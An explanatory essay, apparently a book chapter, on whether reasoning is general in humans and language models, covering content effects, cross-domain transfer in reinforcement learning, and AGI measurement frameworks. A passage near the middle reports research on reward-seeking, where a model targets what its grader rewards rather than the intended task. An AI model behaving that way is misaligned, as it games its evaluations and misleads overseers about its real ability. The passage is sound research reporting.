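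In support of this view, *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) reports that people who received feedback on repeated selection tasks switched from choosing cards that matched the rule to choosing possible counterexamples. People who take longer also tend to do better. But content still affects people who think slowly. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), the slowest 15 per cent of participants, who spent more than 80 seconds on a selection task, beat chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones. The paper also cites a study in which fewer than half of academic mathematicians solved the arbitrary version. If people have a general System 2, it often fails to apply the logic even when they have the training and the time.

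### Content effects in language models

Lampinen and colleagues gave the same kinds of problem to people and to several older language models, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers. On easy inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models were both mostly right whatever the content. On syllogisms, both showed belief bias. On the selection task, the models generally outperformed people, but both did better with realistic rules. The models were less confident about the inferences and syllogisms that took people longer.

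The resemblance weakens one argument for two systems. A single network showed both biased and consistent reasoning, depending on the task. After a few worked examples, Chinchilla went from strong bias to nearly perfect scores on the easy inferences. People's mix of intuitive and logical answers therefore need not come from two mechanisms, although it still might.

Reasoning models show much less belief bias when they work through intermediate steps. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested models on 1,280 syllogisms and measured the effect of content as

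content effect = ½ [(accuracy on valid arguments with plausible conclusions − accuracy on valid arguments with implausible ones) + (accuracy on invalid arguments with implausible conclusions − accuracy on invalid arguments with plausible ones)]

A content-effect score of 0 means that plausibility makes no difference, and 1 means that it decides every answer. When Qwen3-14B had to answer immediately, it scored 0.213. It correctly classified as valid 97 per cent of valid arguments with plausible conclusions, but only 61 per cent of those with implausible ones. A researcher with this bias would reject many sound arguments for surprising results. When the model generated intermediate steps before answering, the figure for implausible conclusions rose to 93 per cent and the score fell below 0.02.

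Inside the models, however, Bertolazzi and colleagues found overlapping patterns of activity for validity and truth. One pattern distinguished arguments the model classified as valid from those it classified as invalid, and the other distinguished true statements from false ones. The patterns overlapped considerably even when the models worked through intermediate steps, and adding the "true" pattern could change whether a model classified an argument as valid. A system can therefore give answers that hardly depend on content without having a separate, content-free representation of logic.

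The best models also show much less of this bias than the worst. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on syllogisms in which logic and plausibility either agreed or conflicted. The best models' accuracy differed by less than two percentage points between the two kinds of syllogism, while the worst model's differed by 47.

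Selection tasks still produce a large content effect in some reasoning models. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 80 deontic and 80 descriptive rules, many of which contained "not". The table shows the results for five of these models when they were given no worked examples.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Correct on deontic rules | Correct on descriptive rules |
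|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 98.8% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 67.5% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 77.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 62.5% | 52.5% |

Every model did better on deontic rules, which state duties, than on descriptive ones. No language model evolved to catch cheats, so the advantage doesn't require an evolved procedure. Models could have learned it from text by people who reason this way, or learned it because it helps to predict text about ordinary situations. The advantage might not depend on duties, because the deontic rules also made practical sense, while the descriptive ones paired letters and numbers arbitrarily.

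The largest reasoning models also make a different mistake from people, who usually overlook the card that could reveal a counterexample. On descriptive rules, gpt-oss-120b chose that card 95 per cent of the time and lost marks mainly by turning over cards it didn't need. Turning those over would be correct if "if" meant "if and only if", so the model may have misread the rule more often than it reasoned badly about it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may have a smaller gap or none.

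### Changing the numbers or the size of a problem

Other experiments keep the same subject and change details that should not affect the method. *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 study by researchers at Apple, turned school arithmetic questions into templates and varied the names and numbers. Models of the time scored differently from one version to the next, and generally scored lower when the numbers changed. Their scores fell much further when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In one question about picking kiwis, the remark was that some were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the small ones. This suggested that the models had partly learned what such questions usually look like, since the details in a school problem normally matter.

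Another Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), varied the size of puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The others involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and crossing a river. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, while reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Since the rules are the same at every size, one might expect a system that had fully grasped a general method to solve the large puzzles too.

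*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the tests had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the models had limited space in which to write their answers. The space limit is a serious problem for the Tower of Hanoi, because a stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for 7 discs, 1,023 for 10 and 32,767 for 15.

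Even without a limit on space, a longer answer leaves more room for error. A solver who understood the method perfectly and made each move correctly 99.9 per cent of the time would complete 7 discs without error in 88 per cent of attempts and 10 discs in 36 per cent, but would almost never complete 15. Scores would fall sharply as discs were added, even though the solver understood the method just as well. A person working by hand would have the same trouble and would do better to write a program that prints the moves.

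This does not explain every failure. The reply points out that the length of a solution is a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty, since a long Tower of Hanoi solution repeats a simple routine while a short river crossing can require searching through many possibilities. A collapse in accuracy on solvable puzzles with short answers would be better evidence of weak reasoning. Both Apple studies tested models that developers have since replaced, so neither establishes a limit on what AI can do in late 2026.

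### What content effects can prove

Content effects are good evidence that people, and any models that show the same effects, don't reason only by rules that ignore subject matter, but they are much weaker evidence against a general reasoning system. Such a system could take account of content, as Oaksford and Chater's investigator does by considering how rare sickness is. It could also reason correctly from a misunderstanding of the problem.

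Content effects alone can't show that a model lacks something people have, because people show them too. Critics of AI sometimes conclude from such errors that a model is not really reasoning, but by that standard most of Wason's students were not reasoning either. Stronger evidence would be a change of content that makes the model fail and leaves people unaffected, in a test where both have understood the question and have room to answer it. The irrelevant kiwis may have been such a change in 2024, if schoolchildren would have ignored them.

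A complete absence of content effects would also not show that a system reasons in general. A short program that checks the form of syllogisms gives the same answer whether they concern students or professors, but it cannot do anything else. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry to a contest that rewards accuracy on syllogisms and penalises content effects. The entry combines language models with formal verification, in which a program checks the logic. That may be a good way to judge arguments reliably, but someone still has to put the problem into a form the checker can use, which is often the difficult part in ordinary life.

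## Experiments on whether reasoning skill transfers between domains

If a person or an AI model uses one trainable capacity for all reasoning, practice in one subject should improve reasoning in others. Researchers test this by training a group on one task, then comparing its performance on a second task with that of an untrained group. Psychologists call any benefit "near transfer" if the two tasks are similar, such as two memory games, and "far transfer" if they are different, such as a memory game and a mathematics exam.

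Transfer can also distinguish between general ability, Thomson's sampling model and mutualism, which can all produce the same correlations but predict different effects of training. If training raises a general ability that the tests depend on equally, all the scores should rise by the same amount. In the sampling example, any two tests share about half of their mental elements, so strengthening every element behind one test should raise the other about half as much. In the mutualism example, raising one skill's own limit raises each of the other skills a quarter as much.

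If training in one domain doesn't improve reasoning in others, that is weaker evidence against a general reasoning faculty than against general reasoning as a target for AI automation. People might have a general capacity that is as hard to change as an adult's height, but an AI developer needs one that training can improve.

### Transfer in people

In the nineteenth century, many teachers defended Latin and geometry by arguing that they trained the mind as a whole. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this idea in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901). In one experiment, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles until they were much better at it, but they improved much less at estimating the areas of other shapes and sizes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only to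 the extent that the two share elements.

People often fail to notice that two problems share a solution. In experiments that Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published from 1980 onwards, participants had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays. Strong rays would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weak ones would leave the tumour unharmed. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads, because a large force would have set off mines.

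| Condition | Approximate share who found the answer |
|---|---|
| No story | 10% |
| Read the story first | 30% |
| Read the story and were told it might help | 75% |

Most people could therefore apply the general's method to the tumour, but fewer than half of them realised it was relevant without being given a hint. This is a small version of the problem that worried Fodor, since nothing about fortresses suggests that they are relevant to medicine.

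Brain training is a more direct attempt to improve a general capacity. Working memory is closely related to fluid reasoning, so exercising it might improve reasoning of every kind. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of many studies of this idea in *Working Memory Training in Typically Developing Children* (2017). Training improved performance on similar memory tasks by 0.46 standard deviations, but on other skills, such as mathematics and fluid reasoning, by only 0.12. In a 2019 review of several kinds of cognitive training, Sala, Gobet and colleagues found that transfer to dissimilar skills disappeared once they allowed for placebo effects and for journals' preference for positive results. The children may have learned tricks for particular memory tasks without improving their working memory.

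Long training in a subject gives more encouraging results. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett studied graduate students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. Over two years, the psychology and medical students became much better at statistical reasoning, including about everyday events. The psychology, medical and law students all improved at problems about "if" statements, while the chemistry students did not improve at either kind of reasoning. The comparison is not a true experiment because students choose their own subjects, but initial differences between them would not explain why they improved at different things.

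If the training had improved reasoning in general, it should have helped the chemists too. It seems more likely that the psychologists and doctors learned rules that apply to many subjects, such as not trusting a small sample. The shared element would then be an abstract rule, which people can use on far more problems than skill at judging rectangles.

Schooling has the broadest effect. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people from studies designed to separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of more able children to stay at school longer. They estimated that each extra year adds one to five IQ points. But some of the gain may come from direct practice, since pupils spend those years learning words, arithmetic and how to sit tests. An earlier study by Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary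 (2015) also found that a model in which education improves specific skills fitted the data better than one in which it raises *g*.

### Models trained on one subject

AI researchers can control training much more closely. They usually start with a base model, which has only been trained to predict text (pretraining), and train copies of it on different subjects. They can use reinforcement learning or imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce another model's worked solutions.

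Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other subjects. The models differed in many ways, so the researchers also trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems by the two methods. The table gives percentage scores for the better of their two imitation runs.

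| Test | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Conversation, instructions and similar (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

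Reinforcement learning and imitation both raised mathematics scores by more than 20 points, but only reinforcement learning also improved everything else. Imitation changed the model's internal activity more, and made it worse at programming and following instructions. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly made logical words such as "but" and "so" more likely, while imitation also made many words unrelated to the task more likely. This fits the idea that the model trained with reinforcement learning learned ways of arguing that are useful in any subject.

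The average gain on the science, programming, planning and medical tests is about 21 points, but this overstates the transfer because much of it comes from the planning test. Without that test, the average is about 9.5 points. The base model scored so low on planning that it may often have failed to give an answer in the required form, which is easier to fix than poor planning.

Skills learned by imitation sometimes transfer. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model further training on logic puzzles alone and tested it on 100 very hard mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. It solved 16 per cent before this training, 23 per cent after imitating another model's puzzle solutions, and 29 per cent after reinforcement learning as well. By contrast, *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*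 (2026) reports that when models were trained to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, their gains on other mathematics tests came from reinforcement learning and not from imitation. Whether imitation transfers may depend largely on whether the solutions contain methods the model lacks.

### Which subjects benefit

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six domains at a time. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science whichever domain they were trained on. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) only when they were trained on that same domain. The researchers think this is because mathematics, programming and science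 are common in pretraining text, so any training in reasoning helps a model use what it learned in pretraining.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar results with a smaller model. In *When Domains Interact*, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from each of four subjects. The logic problems concerned knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table shows the model's gain on each test in percentage points.

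| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Practising puzzles raised the model's mathematics score by 18 points, about 70 per cent of the gain from practising mathematics. Most of what the model learned from the mathematics problems was therefore probably not mathematics. It may have learned to work through steps, check them, or just finish with an answer that the scoring program could read. The science test supports the last explanation. Its questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. The model began at about 10 per cent and reached only 20 per cent after mathematics training. A model that scores below chance can gain points by giving readable answers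 more often, without reasoning any better about science.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) likewise found that brief reinforcement learning mostly taught a model to format its answers. However, 2,000 further training steps raised its accuracy from 30 to 41 per cent under a scoring rule that ignored formatting. Cheng and colleagues tried to rule out formatting as the explanation for their results by training until scores stopped rising. They also found much the same pattern in their larger model, which followed instructions better from the start. Their results are therefore better evidence that some transfer is real.

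The logic and puzzle columns are a stricter test of transfer than the mathematics column, because the model had probably seen far less of these subjects in pretraining. Improvement in a subject that was common in pretraining does not quite pass the transfer test for a coherent target, because the model has already had some training in it. Training on other subjects mostly produced small gains in logic and puzzles.

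Skill in mathematics may also transfer poorly to other subjects, although Pachocki expects it to help with AI research. In the experiments by Yang, Wang and colleagues, training on mathematics improved performance in science less than training on logic or puzzles did. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models of up to 3 billion parameters on six domains and also found that mathematics was among the domains that helped the others least. Training on tables improved simulation scores by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for training on mathematics.

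Transfer can also be negative. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a model on science, then on mathematics, and its score on the science test fell by 12.9 points after the mathematics training. Cheng and colleagues compared training on harder mathematics problems with training on a mixture of easy and hard ones. The harder problems raised scores on a competition mathematics test by 5.9 points but lowered scores on a fairly easy programming test by 9.2. These losses resemble the competition between tasks that LeCun and his colleagues described. All these models are small by the standards of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how much the leading models would lose.

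### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or draws it out

If practice on puzzles improves mathematics because the model already knew the mathematics, reinforcement learning may only draw out abilities the model gained in pretraining. The best-known evidence for this view is in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it solves the problem at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

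The invented example below has two problems, A and B.

| Model | Chance of solving A per attempt | Chance of solving B per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The second model is much more useful to someone who wants an answer on the first attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts at each problem in one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version. They concluded that reinforcement learning made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, but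 that training a model to imitate a stronger one did extend the range of problems it could solve.

A high pass@k score can result from luck. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition used in many of these studies, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. But Yue and colleagues also read the base model's solutions to 25 school arithmetic problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Guessing is even less plausible in programming, where code has to pass several tests.

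Later experiments suggest that their conclusion is too general. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others, so the total fell and hid the gains. Cheng and colleagues reproduced the crossing curves on the AIME with their 7-billion-parameter model but not with their 32-billion-parameter one. On logic puzzles that were probably rare in pretraining, both trained models solved problems that their base models did not. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), training with tools added nothing to pure reasoning but increased the number of tasks that agents could solve by looking up several facts in sequence.

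In *Ring-Zero*, the largest of these experiments, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model on mathematics. The share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) rose early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy on a single attempt kept rising. They conclude that reinforcement learning first discovers solutions and then makes them more reliable. They also write that reinforcement learning cannot supply mathematical ideas missing from pretraining, but they did not test this by removing ideas from the pretraining text.

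Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no single answer because it depends on what the base model can already do. Suppose a model is learning to plan rail journeys:

- If it sometimes produces a complete plan that works, reinforcement learning can make such plans more frequent.
- If it can read timetables and compare times but hardly ever combines them into a working plan, it has to learn the combination.
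- If it cannot read a timetable, it needs other training first.

Qu tested this with invented tasks in three small models. Some models could reliably carry out every component step but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution that training could reward. They began to improve after being given a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar benefit from giving a model a teacher's help on a few problems slightly too hard for it. Qu also describes a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model first learned two functions separately. Through reinforcement learning, it then learned to apply one to the result of the other, and it could use this ability in new settings.

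The distinction between adding an ability and making it reliable is also less clear in long tasks. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete a twenty-step proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99 per cent per step, it will succeed in 82 per cent of attempts. The base model could already do each step, but the ability to complete the proof is new for practical purposes. This may matter a good deal for the open mathematical problems that general-purpose models now solve.

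Still, what reinforcement learning can achieve depends largely on the base model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models of up to a billion parameters on human chess games and then on chess puzzles. Models that predicted moves better after the first stage tended to solve puzzles better after the second. A model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

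Even if reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing abilities, those abilities could still be general. Pretraining covers text on nearly every subject, so a model could learn general methods from it but use them reliably only after further training.

### Varied training

Developers might also create generality by choosing a sufficiently varied set of tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments.

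Training on more kinds of task plausibly favors general strategies over tricks that work on only one kind. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to be rewarded if there are ten kinds, but only ten chances if there are 1,000. A strategy that works on every kind has 10,000 chances in both cases.

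On this account, a model's generality depends partly on its training tasks, and developers can increase it by training on more varied tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained on all six domains usually did at least as well in each domain as models trained on that domain alone. Their final 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43 per cent on 17 tests, compared with 35 per cent for the best rival.

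But transfer means doing well outside the six trained domains, and the results there were mixed. On two sets of such tests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 36 and 19 per cent, slightly below a rival trained mainly on science and mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 55 and 34 per cent, level with the best rival on the first set and about five points ahead on the second. Six domains may not be enough variety to test the prediction properly.

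The strategy that spreads might also be something other than reasoning. Van der Weij and colleagues are particularly concerned with reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and aims for that instead of the intended task. *Physics of RL* describes a simplified mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety can make it dominant even if it is very rare at first.

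The evidence from real models is limited. An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that one OpenAI model sided more with the grader later in its training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a forum post, repeated the experiment with an open model, Olmo 3, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so this result does not refute the prediction about variety.

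Reward-seeking could be mistaken for wide transfer of reasoning skill. A model that learned to predict what graders reward could score higher in every graded subject without getting better at choosing a research project or diagnosing a faulty dishwasher. Researchers could partly guard against this by testing transfer on tasks that are scored differently from the training tasks.

### People and models compared

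The results for people and models can be compared by expressing the benefit of practising something else as a percentage of the benefit of direct practice. In the four-subject experiment, training on the other three subjects gave, on average, 82 per cent of the benefit of direct training for mathematics, 50 per cent for science, 12 per cent for puzzles and 11 per cent for logic. In Sala and Gobet's study of children, far transfer was about 26 per cent of near transfer before they corrected for placebo effects. That figure overstates transfer relative to direct practice, because near transfer is usually smaller than the improvement on the practised task itself.

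The models' high figures for mathematics and science do not show that they transfer skill better than people. A base model has been trained on much mathematical text but has had little practice answering questions, whereas a child in a memory experiment already knows how to take a test. Reinforcement learning may therefore help a model use what it has already learned, roughly as the hint did for Gick and Holyoak's participants. Where models had less to draw on, as in logic and puzzles, far transfer was weak, as it usually is in people.

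Shared elements could explain most of the successes on both sides. Maniparambil and colleagues divided their model's written reasoning into steps such as calculating, checking, proposing a hypothesis and abandoning a failed approach. Before training, the model hardly ever checked its work on the hard mathematics problems. After imitating solutions to puzzles, it checked about four times per problem. Reinforcement learning then produced longer chains of calculating and checking, but made the model propose hypotheses 70 per cent less often. When the researchers also rewarded unusual correct solutions, the model proposed hypotheses more often again and the share of problems it solved rose from 29 to 36 per cent. That is only seven more problems out of 100, but it suggests that useful habits of reasoning carried over from puzzles to mathematics.

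Critics of Thorndike could object that his theory is hard to refute, since researchers can usually find some element that two tasks share once they know that transfer occurred. In AI models, they can measure the overlap beforehand. Each round of training changes a model's parameters in a particular direction, called a gradient. Yang, Liu and colleagues use the approximation

change in error on subject B ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B)

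where η is the size of the training step, and g_A and g_B are the gradients for subjects A and B. The product g_A · g_B is positive if the two subjects call for similar changes, zero if the changes have nothing in common, and negative if they conflict. Training on A should therefore help with B, make no difference or do harm. When the researchers used these overlaps to decide which subject to train on next, average scores rose by up to 2.8 points over a method that considered only how fast the model was learning each subject. The overlaps were small, much as Han and colleagues found that tasks in different domains shared few important neurons.

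A shared element can be very general. Checking an answer is useful in almost any subject, and so is the rule about small samples that the psychology students learned. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory is compatible with a good deal of general reasoning ability if that ability consists of many widely useful methods that a learner can pick up one at a time. In that case, practice in one subject should stop helping with others once the learner has mastered the methods they share. If reasoning is instead a single general capacity, improving it should continue to help with all subjects.

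## Attempts to define and measure the target

Researchers who study transfer choose a few tests, such as logic puzzles or competition mathematics, and see which scores rise. A company that wants to build AGI has to measure all of it, so it first has to decide what AGI includes. Some researchers propose a profile of separate abilities, others a single score modelled on human intelligence tests, and others a measure of how efficiently a system learns something new.

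### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues published a framework in March 2026 with eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing outputs such as text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions. It also has two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which require several of the others at once. No single faculty corresponds to general reasoning, whose parts fall under three of them.

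| Ability | Faculty | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction, induction, finding the best explanation, analogy, mathematical calculation | Reasoning | Basic |
| Planning | Executive functions | Basic |
| Fluid reasoning | Problem solving | Composite |
| Knowledge discovery (new hypotheses, experiments and solutions in science) | Problem solving | Composite |

Burnell and colleagues write that problem solving relies heavily on planning, reasoning and in-context learning (learning from the material the system is given). Someone repairing a dishwasher, for example, has to understand the fault, recall how pumps work, divide the problem into smaller ones, plan the order of the checks and carry them out. OpenAI's automated researcher would need knowledge discovery above all, which is one entry in a long list.

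To measure a system, an evaluator gives it a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The evaluator then gives the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, the evaluator calculates the percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, which produces a profile of ten percentiles.

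One profile that Burnell and colleagues discuss is a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties. Most people would not meet this standard. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, one in eleven would be. Burnell and colleagues don't say which profile would count as AGI. They would want further scrutiny even of a system that reached the 99th percentile on everything, because no sample includes everything people can do.

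The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and many of the necessary tests did not exist when it was published. Burnell and colleagues therefore announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Those five include planning, as an executive function, but not reasoning, so developers in early 2026 could probably measure whether a model drew valid conclusions better than they could measure whether it planned well.

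### Tensions in the framework

Burnell and colleagues want to judge only what a system achieves, but they also write that automatic pattern matching would typically not count as reasoning. If only achievement is judged, two systems that give the same answers to every question must get the same score, even if one reasons and the other only matches patterns.

The remark makes more sense as advice about choosing tests. A system that had memorised common syllogisms would fail on unfamiliar ones, so private and varied tests would expose it. But if a pattern matcher kept succeeding on every new kind of problem, an evaluator who looked only at results would have no reason to score it lower. Burnell and colleagues' definition of fluid reasoning also includes identifying patterns.

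They also call the basic faculties building blocks, although they acknowledge that the faculties overlap. For instance, they list working memory under executive functions but say it involves memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. If a model fails a test of working memory, the evaluator may not know which of these was at fault. Burnell and colleagues ask for tasks that isolate each faculty, but they also cite Kovacs and Conway on overlap, who theorize that tests in many domains draw on the same executive processes. If that theory is right, no reasoning test will isolate reasoning completely. A profile could still show where a system does badly, but it would not always show why.

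The third difficulty, which Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, is that researchers have yet to show how scores on the ten faculties relate to performance in real work. They expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, which is plausible. But fluid intelligence scores did not explain why Smith and colleagues' patients had trouble dividing nine minutes among three hotel jobs. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system on the actual work before using it, whatever its profile.

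### A score based on human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its cognitive abilities. It measures this with a single score based on ten abilities from CHC theory, the standard hierarchy of human abilities. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

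| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these totals record progress up to 2025 and do not measure the best AI in late 2026.

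Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally because they want to reward breadth. Hearing therefore counts for as much as reasoning, and a system could score 90 without being able to solve any unfamiliar problem. The weights affect how close a system seems to be to AGI, but not whether it qualifies, since that requires full marks on every ability. If reasoning were worth 50 points and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-4's score would fall from 27 to 15 and GPT-5's would rise from 57 to 63.

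The two frameworks also classify abilities differently, although both draw on research into human cognition.

| Ability | Burnell and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction and induction | Reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning |
| Planning | Executive functions | On-the-spot reasoning |
| Working out what others think | Social cognition | On-the-spot reasoning |
| Working memory | Executive functions | An ability of its own |
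| Speed | Measured separately, not a faculty | An ability of its own |

A model that drew conclusions perfectly but could not plan might get full marks for reasoning from Burnell and colleagues but not from Hendrycks and colleagues. Two reports that a model "reasons at human level" could therefore be about different abilities.

CHC theory summarises which scores go together in people, but Ilić and Gignac found that language models' scores did not fit the same groups. This weakens the assumption that a model's score on two or three induction puzzles represents a broad ability to reason, as it might in a person. The list of tasks can still be used to test whether an AI can do things that a well-educated adult can do.

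### Penalising weak abilities

An average lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a system with no long-term memory is not general however much it knows, and proposes replacing the average with a family of means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities, and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the scores multiplied together. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more.

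The choice can reverse the ranking of two systems, as in this invented example.

| System | Knowledge | Reasoning | Memory | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 10 | 70 | 46 | 25 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Which ranking is more useful depends on the work. Suppose the scores are percentage chances of success. If a company has many separate tasks, divided equally among the three abilities, system A will complete 70 per cent of them and system B 60 per cent. But if every project requires all three abilities, A will succeed 10 per cent of the time (1 × 1 × 0.1) and B about 22 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). An automated researcher would probably have more work of the second kind.

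Fourati applied the method to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-5's scores had an arithmetic mean of 58 (one point higher than their figure), a geometric mean of 16 and a harmonic mean of 0. Averaging over all values of p from −1 to 1 gave GPT-5 a combined score of 24, compared with 7 for GPT-4.

The 16 is largely arbitrary. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times larger would still have been no more than a tenth of one per cent, but it would have doubled the geometric mean to about 32. The method is also very sensitive to small improvements from a low base. Raising the memory score from 0 to 30 per cent, as Fourati imagines a later model doing, would add only 3 points to the average but lift the geometric mean to about 55.

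Fourati supports the combined score by noting that GPT-5 Pro scored 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, which is closer to GPT-5's 24 than to its 58. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of a human adult's abilities are measured in different units. By December 2026 the best entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition had reached 91 per cent, which is no evidence either way about whether AI could store long-term memories.

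### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

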